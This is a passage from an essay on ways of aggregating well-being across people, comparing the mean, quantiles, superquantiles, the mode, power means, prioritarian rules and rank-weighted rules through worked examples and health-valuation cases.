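Manski and Mullahy advised on a new set of British valuations for the EQ-5D, a questionnaire that describes a person's health on five dimensions. Their case for quantiles begins with a problem in those valuations. Some people regard certain states of health as worse than being dead, but the standard survey only lets them record that a state is moderately worse. Analysts usually treat the lowest permitted answer as a cut-off and estimate how low the answers would have gone using a Tobit model, which assumes that the true values follow a normal distribution. If that assumption is wrong, the estimated mean can be badly wrong. Manski and Mullahy also doubt that people have well-defined values for very poor states of health that they find hard to imagine.

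Suppose ten people value a state at 0.6 and an eleventh values it at −1. The mean is 0.45. If the eleventh person's true value is −10, the mean is −0.36, so the state counts as worse than death on average. The median is 0.6 in both cases.

That stability is useful if the −10 is a guess or the product of a statistical assumption, because such a figure shouldn't decide the result. But if the −10 is an accurate report of how bad life in that state is for the eleventh person, the median leaves out the most important fact in the data. Manski and Mullahy mention two concerns, that the estimates are fragile and that society may not want very negative values to have much influence even if people sincerely hold them. The first is a much stronger reason for using the median than the second.

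The advantage also weakens at the bottom of the distribution. If 15% of respondents give the lowest permitted answer, and that answer covers every level of happiness at or below a cut-off, an analyst knows only that the 10% quantile is no higher than the cut-off. A planner who chose a low quantile to protect the worst off would lack the same information as one who used the mean.

To find quantiles, Manski and Mullahy still need to put different people's health in a single order, which they do with time trade-off questions. Someone might prefer ten years in a given state of health to three years in full health, but prefer four years in full health to those ten. The ten years are then worth between three and four healthy years to that person. Manski and Mullahy treat a given number of healthy years as the same level of utility for everyone. This avoids measuring the size of anyone's gains,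 but it still compares utility between people, and one could object that three healthy years may mean more to one person than to another.

They illustrate the approach with a simulation of a million people over ten years. Each person is in one of 243 states of health, one for each combination of full, moderate or poor health on the five dimensions. The annual risk of death runs from 5% for people in full health to 15% for those in the worst state. The table gives the resulting quality-adjusted life years for three of the states. Most entries are ranges, because the survey questions can only narrow a person's value to an interval.

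| State of health | 10% quantile | Median | 90% quantile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full health on all five dimensions | 2 | 10 | 10 | 7.62 |
| Full health on four, poor on one | 0 to 1 | 3 to 4 | 7 to 8 | 3.14 to 4.06 |
| Full health on one, poor on four | −2 to −1 | 0 | 0 to 1 | −0.52 to 0.31 |

The first row shows the clearest difference. With a 5% risk of death each year, about 60% of people survive the decade, so the median is the full ten years, while early deaths pull the mean down to 7.62. A treatment that prevented all those deaths would raise the mean from 7.62 to 10 and the 10% quantile from 2 to 10, but leave the median at 10. A harmful treatment that cut survival from 60% to 51% would also leave the median at 10. An agency that assessed treatments for this group by the median would therefore conclude that neither had any effect.

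For nearly all the other states that Manski and Mullahy report, the ranges for the mean and the median overlap. Their simulation uses invented distributions of health and preferences, compares no treatments and leaves out costs. It therefore shows how to calculate quantiles from this kind of survey, but not how often a health service would fund different treatments if it used quantiles. Manski and Mullahy consider it indefensible to treat the mean as the only reasonable way of evaluating policy. They accept that anyone who prefers quantiles must decide which one matters.

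### Choosing the quantile

The choice of quantile can matter as much as the choice between the mean and the median. Among the five policies in the shared example, the 30% quantile is highest under D, at 4, the 40% quantile under A, at 5, and the 50% quantile under B, at 8. A planner who moves from the fourth-ranked person to the fifth and then to the sixth therefore chooses a different policy each time. At the 70% quantile, A and B tie for the highest value, at 9.

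For Manski and Mullahy, the choice of quantile expresses how averse the planner is to inequality, with a lower quantile meaning greater aversion. This works well when one policy is better at every rank up to some point and the other is better at every rank above it. D is better than C at the eight lowest ranks and worse at the top three, so a planner who maximises any quantile up to about 73% chooses D, and one who maximises a higher quantile chooses C. But a planner who dislikes inequality usually cares about everyone at the bottom, and a quantile measures the happiness of only one of them.

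Rawls's rule, which maximises the happiness of the worst-off person, is the limiting case of maximising a low quantile. Among eleven people, maximising any quantile up to 9% is the same as following his rule. In a country of 60 million, maximising the 1% quantile would leave 599,999 people below the rank that counts, and the planner could sacrifice any of them for a trivial gain at that rank. Maximising a low quantile can therefore look like a milder version of Rawls's rule, but it lacks the feature that makes his rule attractive, which is that nobody is worse off than the person it protects.

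### Across people and across chances

Discussions of "median utility" often concern one person facing uncertainty, rather than a society. *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Manski, 1986) studied how such a person could choose between actions by comparing a quantile of the utilities each might bring. Suppose someone can have a guaranteed utility of 8, or a gamble with a 60% chance of 9 and a 40% chance of 0. The gamble has a higher median (9) but a lower mean (5.4). A cautious person can maximise a lower quantile, such as the 10% quantile, at which the gamble gives 0 and the guaranteed 8 is better.

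Manski and Mullahy apply the idea to people instead of chances. They describe the substantive difference between the two as profound, though the mathematics is similar. Someone who takes the gamble accepts the 40% chance of 0 in return for their own 60% chance of 9, but the people at 0 in policy B get nothing in return. Even if it is reasonable to ignore unlikely misfortunes in one's own life, that does not justify ignoring a minority of other people.

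A planner whose policies have uncertain effects has to summarise happiness across both people and possible outcomes, and if it uses the median for both, the order can change the answer. Suppose a policy has five equally likely outcomes for five people, and each person's happiness is either 9 or 1. In the first two outcomes, everyone is at 9. Only Ann and Ben are at 9 in the third, only Cat and Dan in the fourth, and only Eve in the fifth. Each person is at 9 in three of the five outcomes, so each person's median across outcomes is 9, and the median of those medians is also 9. But in three of the five outcomes most people are at 1, so taking the median across people first and then across outcomes gives 1. The mean is 5.8 in either order.

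### Chambers's axioms

The economist Christopher Chambers asked which conditions would require someone to use a quantile. His central axiom is ordinal covariance. If a planner relabels everyone's level of well-being with the same strictly increasing function, applying that function to society's old figure must give the new one. Suppose three people are at 1, 4 and 9, and the planner replaces each level with its square root, giving 1, 2 and 3. The median goes from 4 to 2, which is the square root of 4. The mean fails the test because it goes from 4.67 to 2, while the square root of 4.67 is 2.16.

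*Ordinal aggregation and quantiles* (Chambers, 2007) starts from a list of utilities that a planner can compare between people. Ordinal covariance and a mild Pareto condition lead to a broad class of rules, and a further condition narrows the class to ordinary quantiles. *An axiomatization of quantiles on the domain of distribution functions* (Chambers, 2009) starts from distributions that don't identify individuals. It characterises quantiles by ordinal covariance, a requirement that the figure never fall when the distribution improves rank by rank, and a technical continuity condition. The continuity condition is needed because a distribution can have a gap at the chosen rank. For example, if half a population is at 2 and half at 8, any level from 2 to 8 could count as the median, so the rule has to specify one end.

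To see why the result holds, suppose three people are at 2, 6 and 8, and a rule gives society a figure of 5. A planner could stretch the scale so that 5 becomes 5.5 while 2, 6 and 8 stay where they are. The list of levels hasn't changed, so the rule must still give 5, but ordinal covariance requires 5.5. To avoid this contradiction, the rule has to return a level that somebody has. Since an increasing function can turn any three different levels into any other three, a rule that returns the second-lowest level for one such list must do so for every such list.

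Fadina, Liu and Wang (2022), in *One axiom to rule them all*, replace the list with a single axiom that implies the other conditions. It requires covariance under every continuous function that never decreases, including functions that are flat in places and so merge different levels into one. When they extend the axiom to functions that reverse the scale, only the median satisfies it for distributions without gaps. If a planner records unhappiness instead of happiness, the 10% quantile becomes the 90% quantile, and only the median keeps its position. The working paper *Quantiles and Medians* (2005) had already derived a generalised median from a similar condition.

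These theorems clarify what someone who uses quantiles has to believe, but they give much less reason to start using them. Ordinal covariance is natural if well-being has only an order, but a planner who thinks a fall from 8 to 0 is a bigger loss than a fall from 8 to 7 is using information that the axiom discards. Requiring symmetry between happiness and unhappiness also assumes what is in dispute. A planner who gives priority to the worst off thinks the bottom of the scale matters more than the top, and will not accept a condition that treats the two alike.

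### Averaging over the worst-off share

Banks and insurers have met the same problem in measuring risk. They long relied on value at risk, a quantile of their possible losses that marks where the worst cases begin but doesn't measure how bad they get. Fadina and colleagues note that the recent Basel Accords, the international standards for bank regulation, proposed replacing it with expected shortfall, the average loss in those worst cases. The equivalent for well-being is the superquantile, the average level of the worst-off share of the population.

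The worst-off 50% of eleven people is five and a half people, so a planner adds up the five lowest levels and half of the sixth, then divides by 5.5. For policy A this gives (2 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 5 + 3) ÷ 5.5, or 3.45. The next table compares quantiles with superquantiles and shows the highest figure in each column in bold.

| Policy | 30% quantile | 40% quantile | 50% quantile | Average of worst-off 30% | Average of worst-off 40% | Average of worst-off 50% |
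|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | **5** | 6 | 2.70 | 2.95 | 3.45 |
| B | 1 | 1 | **8** | 0.09 | 0.32 | 1.09 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1.39 | 1.64 | 1.91 |
| D | **4** | 4 | 5 | **4.00** | **4.00** | **4.09** |
| E | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The superquantile is much less sensitive to the exact share. Policy D has the highest superquantile for every share up to 64%, where A ties with it, and A has the highest from there to 100%, where the superquantile is the mean. Policy B never has the highest, because the sixth person's two-point gain never makes up for the 14 points lost by the five below.

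The superquantile repairs the median's worst fault, because a loss to anyone in the worst-off share lowers the average. But it doesn't rule out victimisation. Suppose that in policy A the worst-off person falls from 2 to 0 and the three people at 3 each rise to 4. The average for the worst-off half still rises, from 3.45 to 3.64. Within the chosen share the superquantile works like the mean, so one person's gain can outweigh another's loss, but only if the gain is larger. The superquantile also requires a cardinal scale, which quantiles were meant to avoid. And it still fails the strong Pareto condition, because a gain to someone well above the worst-off share leaves it unchanged.

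*Welfare at Risk* (Lambros and Melo, 2025, revised 2026) applies superquantiles to the gains and losses a policy causes, instead of to people's levels. In the earlier example, where three people move from 1, 5 and 9 to 10, 4 and 8, the average level of the worst-off third rises from 1 to 4, while the average change among the worst-affected third is −1. Maximising the first figure protects people who are badly off, while maximising the second protects people the policy harms, including someone who goes from 9 to 8.

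Each person's gain or loss from a training programme is hard to observe, because they either take part or don't, and nobody sees how they would have fared otherwise. Economists can often estimate the average effect on people with given characteristics, such as age or income. Lambros and Melo prove that a superquantile calculated from these group averages is never lower than the true one for individuals. They acknowledge that Kallus proved the same inequality for treatment effects in 2023, and they extend it to a wide class of economic models and to cases where only market data are available.

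Suppose a policy affects two groups of equal size. In the first, half the people gain 6 and half lose 4, so the average gain is 1. In the second, everyone gains 2. The worst-affected quarter of the population gains 1 when measured by group averages, but the quarter who fare worst as individuals lose 4. A positive figure from group averages therefore doesn't establish that the policy is harmless, because averaging within a group can hide the people who lose. If the figure is negative, however, the policy certainly harms some people, even when its mean effect is positive.

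Lambros and Melo also reverse the calculation. A government can fix a loss it considers serious, say $1,000, and calculate a lower bound on the size of the largest group whose losses average at least that much. Both calculations depend on the mix of people in the data. An estimate from one region may be too optimistic for another with more people in the groups that lose, so they provide a version that takes the worst result over all populations within a chosen statistical distance of the one studied. That version is valid only if the distance is large enough to include the population the policy will apply to.

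## The mode

A planner who maximises the mode chooses the policy whose most common level of happiness is highest, which in the shared example is C. Wolff suggests that "the greatest happiness of the greatest number" could be read as stating this view. On that reading, a planner would find the biggest group and make its members as happy as possible.

Bentham called the phrase a "fundamental axiom" in 1776. According to Burns's *Happiness and Utility* (2005), Bentham most likely found it in the 1768 English translation of a book on crime and punishment by the Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria. The philosopher Francis Hutcheson had used a similar phrase decades earlier. In a passage reproduced in Liberty Fund's *Portrait of Francis Hutcheson*, he holds that if two actions produce equal degrees of happiness, the one that reaches more people is better. Since both the degree of happiness and the number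 of people count, this suggests maximising the total. Joseph Priestley came closer to Wolff's reading in 1768. In a sentence quoted in *Joseph Priestley*, a short online profile, he made the happiness of "the majority of the members of the state" the standard for all its affairs. But a majority is more than half the population, and the largest group, such as the three people at 9 in C, may be much smaller.

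The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jeremy Bentham* (2015) explains that Bentham thought of a community's happiness as the aggregate of its members' happiness. In 1822 he wrote that government should aim at the greatest happiness of all, and that he spoke of the greatest number only because one person's happiness can compete with another's. By 1829 he had dropped "of the greatest number", arguing that a community's total happiness will fall if a planner counts only the majority's feelings. Burns thinks Bentham feared that the phrase could justify enslaving Catholics in Great Britain or Protestants in Ireland. The mode is therefore a poor guide to what Bentham meant, and his objection applies to it even more strongly, since the largest group may be a minority.

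### Raising the level or enlarging the group

Like the slogan with its two superlatives, "maximise the mode" is ambiguous. It could mean raising the most common level of happiness or increasing the number of people at that level. Wolff illustrates this with dress sizes. If more women wear size 16 than any other size, maximising the mode could mean making 18 the most common size or moving the women who wear 14 or 18 to size 16.

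Applied to happiness, the first instruction selects C and the second selects E, where all eleven people share the same level, although everyone is better off in D. Wolff combines the two by first raising the most common level and then moving as many people to it as possible. Even as a tie-breaker, the second instruction can favour making people worse off. If the people at 5 and 6 in policy A fell to 3, the mode would still be 3, but five people would share it instead of three. Wolff presumes that a planner would prefer to move people up from below, though he says this needs further examination.

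### Grouping people by happiness or by class

Wolff distinguishes two kinds of mode utilitarianism. The reflexive kind groups people by how happy they are and tries to make the largest group's level as high as possible. The irreflexive kind groups people by another trait, such as social class, and tries to make the largest group happy. Wolff draws the distinction from the example of dress sizes. It would be odd to want everyone's dress size to rise, but a shop has good reason to please its largest group of customers.

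In a society of four farmers, three miners, two clerks and two soldiers, an irreflexive planner would look only at the farmers, but would still need a way to combine their happiness levels. If one policy puts them at 2, 2, 5 and 9 and another at 1, 4, 6 and 6, the first has the higher mean (4.5 against 4.25) and the second has the higher median (5 against 3.5). The planner therefore still has to choose which measure to maximise within the group. Wolff's hybrid version takes the mode again among the farmers, which favours the second policy because its modal level is 6, against 2 for the first.

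None of these calculations includes the happiness of the other seven people. A planner could make all of them miserable for the slightest gain to the farmers, which Wolff compares to the morality of certain revolutionary groups that advance one class without restraint. The result also depends on a classification that somebody has to justify. Grouping the same eleven people by religion or region might put a different set of people first. And the rule no longer depends only on the distribution of happiness. If a farmer at 6 and a miner at 2 exchanged levels, the distribution would stay the same, but the planner would consider society worse off.

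### When gains lower the mode

Grouping people by happiness avoids favouring a named class, but it allows the mode to fall when some people become happier and nobody loses, which cannot happen with the mean or the median. For example, suppose five people have happiness levels of 3, 3, 7, 7 and 7. If one of the people at 7 rises to 8 and another rises to 9, the levels become 3, 3, 7, 8 and 9, and the mode falls from 7 to 3. The change is an improvement under the strong Pareto condition, but a planner who maximises the mode would prevent it.

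The mode also fails the weak condition. If the same five people move to 4, 4, 8, 9 and 10, each of them gains at least one point, but the mode falls from 7 to 4. The mode depends on how many people share a level, so it can fall when people leave the most common level for a better one. Wolff doesn't discuss this failure. It is more serious than any of the five problems he considers for the mode, because it can occur even when no one's interests conflict.

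Something similar happened to wages in Spain. According to the *Encuesta de Estructura Salarial (EES)*, the pay survey of Spain's national statistics office (INE), the minimum wage moved low-paid workers into the €14,000 to €15,000 bracket in 2022, making it the most common one. The Corner's *The most common salary in Spain* reports that the most common wage was above €18,000 from 2018 to 2021 and fell to €14,586 in 2022. Wages are not well-being, and the workforce changes from year to year, so this isn't a strict case of the mode falling while nobody lost. But a government that judged its policies by the most common wage would have had a reason to oppose a measure that raised the lowest wages.

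### Where the bands begin and end

Wolff regards happiness as continuous. If a planner could measure it precisely enough, perhaps no two people would have the same level, so no level would be more common than any other. Wolff therefore sorts people into rough bands, such as the anxious, the contented and the cheerful, and looks for the band with the most people.

The choice of bands can determine which policy wins. The table applies two sets of bands to the shared example. Each band covers two levels, but one set starts at level 1 and the other at level 0.

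| Policy | Mode of exact levels | Bands 0, 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8, 9–10 | Bands 0–1, 2–3, 4–5, 6–7, 8–9, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | **9–10** | 2–3 |
| B | 0 | **9–10** | 0–1 |
| C | **9** | 1–2 and 3–4 (tie) | 2–3 |
| D | 4 | 5–6 | **4–5** |
| E | 3 | 3–4 | 2–3 |

With pairs starting at 1, A's mode moves from 3 to the top band, because four people are at 9 or 10 and only three are at 3 or 4. C loses first place because its mode is now a tie between two low bands with four people each. A and B tie for the highest mode, but only because 0 has its own band. If the planner adds 0 to the lowest band, that band contains five people in B, so A wins alone. With pairs starting at 0, the planner chooses D, although everyone's happiness is the same in every column.

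*The Modal Age of Statistics* (Chacón, 2018) describes a method from 1964 that avoids fixed band edges by sliding an interval of fixed length along the data and taking the midpoint of the position that covers the most observations. Somebody still has to choose the length, and the choice can change the mode. If the interval is one point long, B's mode is 0.5, because five people are at 0 or 1. If it is two points long, B's mode is 9, because six people are between 8 and 10.

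Even with agreed bands, a few people can move the mode a long way. In 2024, according to INE's *Wage Structure Survey*, the most common wage in Spain was €16,520, but its band contained only 3.8% of earners. Every band between €17,000 and €23,000 contained more than 3.5%. If about another 0.3% of all earners had been in the €22,000 to €23,000 band, the most common wage would have been about €6,000 higher.

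### The peak of a continuous distribution

For continuous data, statisticians define the mode as the peak of the density, the curve that shows how thickly people cluster around each level. The lognormal distribution is a useful example because its mean, median and mode have simple formulas. Happiness is lognormally distributed if its logarithm follows a bell curve with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*. In the table, exp(*x*) means *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *x*.

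| | Mean | Median | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | exp(*m* + *s*²/2) | exp(*m*) | exp(*m* − *s*²) |
| *m* = 1, *s* = 0.5 | 3.08 | 2.72 | 2.12 |
| *m* = 1, *s* = 1 | 4.48 | 2.72 | 1.00 |

The density at a level *x* is proportional to (1/*x*) × exp(−(ln *x* − *m*)²/2*s*²). Its logarithm is a constant minus ln *x* minus (ln *x* − *m*)²/2*s*². Setting the slope to zero gives ln *x* = *m* − *s*², the formula for the mode. The factor 1/*x* puts the peak below the median because equal steps in ln *x* cover wider ranges of happiness at higher levels, which spreads people more thinly there.

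Raising *s* from 0.5 to 1 increases happiness at every rank above the middle and reduces it at every rank below. The mean rises because the gains are larger than the losses, the median stays the same, and the mode falls by more than half. A planner who maximises the mean chooses the wider spread, one who maximises the mode chooses the narrower one, and one who maximises the median is indifferent.

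Whether maximising the mode protects the worse off depends on which way the distribution is skewed. Suppose each person's happiness is 10 minus a lognormal amount, so that the long tail consists of very unhappy people. Raising *s* from 0.5 to 1 now lowers the mean from 6.92 to 5.52 and raises the mode from 7.88 to 9. A planner maximising the mode would choose the wider spread, although it makes the people at the bottom much worse off.

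The peak also depends on the scale. Wolff thinks that the mode, like the median, requires only ordinal comparisons. That is true once the planner has sorted people into named bands, but not when the mode is the peak of a density. If the planner records the logarithm of happiness instead, everyone stays in the same order, but both lognormal curves now peak at 1 (a happiness of 2.72), so the planner who preferred the narrower spread is now indifferent.

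Estimating the mode takes much more data than estimating the mean. Chacón reports that, under standard assumptions about the curve's smoothness, no method can make the error shrink faster than *n*^(−2/7), where *n* is the number of people in the sample. The error in a sample mean typically shrinks as *n*^(−1/2). Halving the error therefore takes four times as many people for the mean and about eleven times as many for the mode.

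### Victims outside the largest group

Both of Wolff's versions avoid utility monsters for the same reason the median does, since one extremely happy person doesn't change which level is most common. Elimination remains a problem, because in policy A the deaths of two of the three people at 3 would leave 9 and 10 as the joint most common levels.

Victimisation is harder to assess because the mode, unlike the median, can rise without a majority reaching the new level. Wolff still sees some protection against it in the reflexive version. If a planner made the contented cheerful by making everyone else anxious, the anxious might outnumber the cheerful and become the new mode. Planners also can't predict the effects of their policies exactly, so they would have to leave a margin for error, which would limit the sacrifice further.

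A planner can get around this by spreading the victims across several bands. Suppose 100 people are all in the second-highest of five bands. The planner moves 21 people to the top band, leaves 20 where they are, and splits the other 59 into groups of 20, 20 and 19 across the three lowest bands. The mode rises by one band, while 59 people become worse off and only 21 gain. Even if the top band led by a wide margin, with 30 people there and 17 or 18 in each of the other bands, more than half the population would still lose. Wolff leaves open how the reflexive version compares with other forms of average utilitarianism on this point. The example is still worse than anything that maximising the median would permit from the same starting point, because the median could rise only if at least half the people gained.

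### The most common life

The best argument for the mode is that it can describe how people usually live. Chacón's example is family incomes in the Philippines in 2015. The mean was about 247,600 pesos, but more than 65% of families had less than 225,000. The median was about 164,100 and the mode about 106,200. The narrowest range containing half of the families ran from about 57,900 to 182,100, so Chacón considers the mode the most faithful picture of a typical family. The median also falls within that range, though near the top.

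The advantage is clearer when a distribution has more than one peak. Chacón examined the distances of 128,065 shots by NBA players and found four peaks. The mean and median were both between 13 and 14 feet, a distance from which players seldom shoot, while the highest peak was at 24.5 feet, just behind the three-point line. Similarly, Policy B has a mean of 5.09, although nobody is between 1 and 8. But its mode of 0 also describes it poorly, since six of the eleven people are at 8 or above. Reporting every peak would describe B better, but it wouldn't provide a way to rank policies.

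Dutch politicians explain the effects of their policies using a typical citizen called Jan Modaal, whose surname is Dutch for "modal". In DutchNews.nl's *Dictionary of Dutchness*, he earned about €36,000 in 2009 and has two children and a wife who doesn't work. Critics call him unrealistic because his family arrangement dates from the 1970s. Updating each detail wouldn't necessarily make him typical, since the most common income and the most common kind of household may rarely occur together.

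A typical case can still help people understand a policy, and the mode is the best single guess when only an exact match counts, so a shop that can stock only one dress size should choose the most common one. But the shop takes its customers' sizes as given, whereas a planner can change how happy people are. In the earlier example, moving the five people from 3, 3, 7, 8 and 9 back to 3, 3, 7, 7 and 7 would make 7 the most common level instead of 3. The new mode would be an accurate description of the distribution, but the planner would have raised it by making two people worse off and nobody better off.

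## Rules that look at the shape of the distribution

The median and the mode each depend on one part of the distribution, while the mean uses everyone's level but does not reflect how far apart the levels are. A planner can instead use everyone's level and give extra weight to people lower down, so that of two societies with the same mean, the more equal one scores higher. In the shared example, most rules of this kind lead to A or D, depending on how much extra weight the planner gives.

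### Power means

To calculate a power mean, a planner raises each person's level to a power *q*, averages the results, and then reverses the first step by raising the average to the power 1/*q*:

*M* = ((*w*₁^*q* + *w*₂^*q* + … + *w*ₙ^*q*) ÷ *n*)^(1/*q*)

When *q* is 1, this is the ordinary mean. When *q* is 0, the formula would require dividing by zero, so we use its limit as *q* approaches 0, which is the geometric mean (the *n*th root of the product of all the levels). For two people at 2 and 8, the power mean is 5 when *q* is 1, 4 when *q* is 0 and 3.2 when *q* is −1. Lowering *q* moves the result towards the lower level and raising it moves the result towards the higher one, so any *q* below 1 favours the worse off and any *q* above 1 favours the better off.

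| *q* | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mean) | **6.18** | 5.09 | 4.27 | 4.82 | 3.00 |
| 0 (geometric mean) | **5.36** | 0 | 3.24 | 4.75 | 3.00 |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 4.56 | 0 | 2.44 | **4.68** | 3.00 |
| −∞ (minimum) | 2 | 0 | 1 | **4** | 3 |

The choice switches from A to D when *q* falls below about −0.82, although nobody's happiness has changed. B scores 0 whenever *q* is 0 or less, because one person at 0 makes the whole score 0. Even a society with one person at 0 and ten at 10 would then rank below E.

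Economists know this family from Anthony Atkinson's 1970 paper on income inequality. As Adler and Norheim explain in their introduction to *Prioritarianism in Practice* (2022), Atkinson looked for the income that, if everyone had it, would be as good for society as the actual unequal incomes. For well-being, this "equally distributed equivalent" is the power mean. When *q* is 0, a society with everyone at 5.36 is as good as A, whose mean is 6.18. The planner would accept losing 13% of A's total well-being if the rest were shared equally. Atkinson used this percentage to measure inequality, and for D it is only 1.5%.

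Atkinson's own parameter is inequality aversion, γ, which equals 1 − *q*. A small gain to someone at level *w* gets a weight of 1/*w*^γ. A small gain to a person at 2 therefore counts four times as much as the same gain to a person at 8 if γ is 1, and sixteen times as much if γ is 2. When γ is 2, the rule uses the harmonic mean, and if two people start at the same level, no gain to one can make up for halving the other's level. For example, two people at 4 have a harmonic mean of 4, and if one falls to 2, the harmonic mean stays below 4 however high the other rises.

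Atkinson's rule also depends on where the scale puts zero. If everyone's score rose by one point, the harmonic mean would be 5.83 for A and 5.70 for D, so a planner with γ at 2 would switch from D to A. The Kolm–Pollak rule avoids this by maximising −(exp(−β*w*₁) + … + exp(−β*w*ₙ)), where β is a positive number that sets the degree of priority. The relative weight of two people depends on the number of points between them, which stays the same if everyone's score rises equally. Unlike Atkinson's rule, however, it depends on the size of a point. The choice of β also matters, since the rule selects A when β is 0.3 and D when β is 0.5. Chen and Hooker (2022), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, propose giving AI systems objectives of this general kind.

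### Priority by level

Atkinson's rule belongs to a family of prioritarian rules, which maximise *g*(*w*₁) + *g*(*w*₂) + … + *g*(*w*ₙ). The function *g* always rises with well-being, but it becomes flatter, because prioritarians think a gain of a given size matters less morally when it goes to someone better off. An earlier example used a square root to convert income into well-being, and a prioritarian can use the same function to convert well-being into moral value.

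Derek Parfit made the idea prominent in a 1991 lecture, using a case from Thomas Nagel. A family with one healthy child and one seriously ill child must move to either a city or a suburb. In the city, where the ill child can get treatment, the healthy child would be at 20 and the ill child at 10. In the suburb they would be at 25 and 9. The suburb has the higher total, 34 against 30, but a prioritarian may choose the city because the ill child's one point matters more than the healthy child's five, though the priority has to be fairly strong. If we add the square roots of the scores, the suburb still wins by 8 to 7.63, and Atkinson's rule favours the city only if γ is above about 1.9.

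Parfit stressed that the ill child's gain matters more because of how badly off the child is in absolute terms, not because the child is worse off than a sibling. He compared this to altitude. People high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, and would find it just as hard if nobody lived in the valley. Prioritarian rules are therefore separable, like the total.

They differ from the total in how they treat equalising transfers. Adler (2013), in *The Pigou-Dalton Principle and the Structure of Distributive Justice*, defines such a transfer as one in which the person with less gains exactly what the person with more loses, the two don't change places, and nobody else's holdings change. Moving one point from a person at 10 to the person at 2 in policy A is an example. The total stays the same, but every prioritarian score rises. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism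 as a Theory of Value* (2025), prioritarian rules are the only ones that meet all of the following conditions in a fixed population:

- The ranking depends only on people's levels of well-being, and not on who has which level.
- The ranking satisfies the strong Pareto condition.
- An equalising transfer is an improvement.
- The ranking is separable.
- Very small changes in people's levels cannot overturn a definite preference.

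John Broome has questioned whether prioritarianism differs from utilitarianism. If a prioritarian measures well-being as *w* and adds up the square roots, a utilitarian could call √*w* the true measure of well-being, add that up, and rank every policy the same way. Prioritarians reply that the measure of well-being has to be settled first. If there is independent evidence that going from 1 to 4 improves someone's life more than going from 4 to 6, a utilitarian can't relabel the scale to make the second improvement look as large as the first. Without such evidence, nobody could tell from a planner's choices alone which view the planner held.

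Parfit thought people could decide how much priority to give the worse off only by using their judgement. But Nebel and Stefánsson, in *Calibration Dilemmas in the Ethics of Distribution*, show that mild judgements about small differences can lead to extreme ones about large differences. Suppose a prioritarian would rather keep two people at the same level than let one rise by 1 point while the other falls by 0.9, whatever level they start from. This seems reasonable, since it gives up only 0.1 points in total. But the prioritarian must then also refuse to let one person fall by 8 points even if the other would gain a million.

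To see why, give the first point above the starting level a moral value of 1. The mild preference means each further point is worth at most 0.9 times the one before it, so however many points the winner gains, their total value is no more than 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which is 10. Each point below the starting level is worth at least 1/0.9 times the one above it, so the loser's eight points are worth at least 13.2 in total.

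Holding the mild preference only at some levels doesn't avoid the problem under Atkinson's rule, because a single such judgement puts a lower limit on γ. On a longer scale, preferring two people at 50 to one at 49.1 and one at 51 requires a γ of about 5.6 or more. With that much inequality aversion, two people at 50 are also better than one at 42 and another at any level, however high. Nebel and Stefánsson consider giving up the aversion to small inequalities or accepting its extreme consequences, and find both unattractive. A planner therefore shouldn't choose γ by thinking only about small trade-offs, though the result doesn't refute prioritarian rules.

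### Priority by rank

A rank-weighted rule multiplies each person's level by a weight that depends on their rank, with the largest weight for the worst off. The superquantile is one such rule, since it weights people equally within the worst-off share and gives no weight to anyone above it. A better-known example uses the weights behind the Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality. The best-off *k* people out of eleven get a combined weight of (*k*/11)². The ten best off therefore get 100/121, which leaves 21/121 for the worst-off person. The next person gets 19/121, and so on down to 1/121 for the best off.

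With these weights, A scores 4.51, D 4.37, E 3.00, B 2.78 and C 2.65. If the planner replaces the square with a cube, the worst-off person's weight rises from about 17% to 25%. D then scores 4.18 and A 3.67. As with power means, the choice between A and D depends on the exponent.

In *Relative Priority* (2023), the philosopher Lara Buchak defends rank-weighting on grounds that should appeal to prioritarians. She agrees with them that an equal distribution is better than an unequal one with the same total, and that inequality is not bad in itself. But she distinguishes how good a life is from how much it counts towards the good of the group. An engineer who judges a chain by its weakest link thinks that we learn most about the chain from that link, not that a link becomes weaker when the others become stronger. Similarly, Buchak holds that we learn most about how good a society is from the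 lives of the worse off.

In her example, Bob is at 100, Ann at 200 and Cecil at 300, and the weights are 5, 3 and 1. The society scores 500 + 600 + 300, or 1,400. If all three were at 200, it would score 1,800.

Buchak prefers this to priority by level partly because of choices that affect only one person. Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve describe a patient who is equally likely to develop a severe or a slight impairment and needs treatment before anyone knows which. One treatment would leave her at 4 if the impairment is severe and at 7 if it is slight. The other would leave her at 2 or 10. The second gives her higher expected well-being, 6 against 5.5, so it seems the better choice for her. But a prioritarian who averages the square roots of her possible levels would choose the first, which gets 2.32 against 2.29. A rank-weighted rule avoids this conflict because it gives all the weight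 to the only person affected.

Prioritarians can reply by applying the square root to the patient's expected well-being, which makes the second treatment better, or by saying that their rule is only for conflicts between people. Buchak still thinks they must explain why a stranger's moral reason to help someone should be weaker or stronger than that person's own reason to want the help. She adds that a rank-weighted rule doesn't need a fixed zero. Adding one point to everyone's score raises every policy's weighted average by one point, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

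The main objection is that rank-weighted rules are not separable. Suppose Cecil lives on a distant planet, and a choice affects only Ann and Bob. One option puts them at 125 and 200, the other at 100 and 300. If Cecil is at 150, the first option scores 1,275 and the second 1,250. If he is at 0, the first scores 575 and the second 600. Cecil's level changes which option the rule favours, even though the choice doesn't affect him, because it determines whether Ann is the worst off or in the middle.

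Buchak answers that the good is always the good of some group. One option is better for Ann and Bob alone, whatever happens to Cecil. If the group includes all three, it's no surprise that Cecil's level matters. But a planner then has to decide which group to consider, and that choice can change the policy. A health service could rank two treatments one way for the patients who might receive them and the other way for the whole country, even if the choice of treatment affected nobody else.

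Larry Temkin doubts that separability is a virtue. He imagines space travellers who could divert a mineral-rich asteroid to a planet whose inhabitants would benefit. He thinks the travellers should be willing to sacrifice more of their own well-being if the inhabitants are the worst off in the universe than if they are the best off, even though the inhabitants start at the same level and gain the same amount in both cases. A prioritarian can reply that the benefit is equally valuable either way, but that if the inhabitants are the best off, it is regrettable that the asteroid can't reach somebody who needs it more. This explains some of the intuition, but not why the travellers should sacrifice more in one case than in the other.

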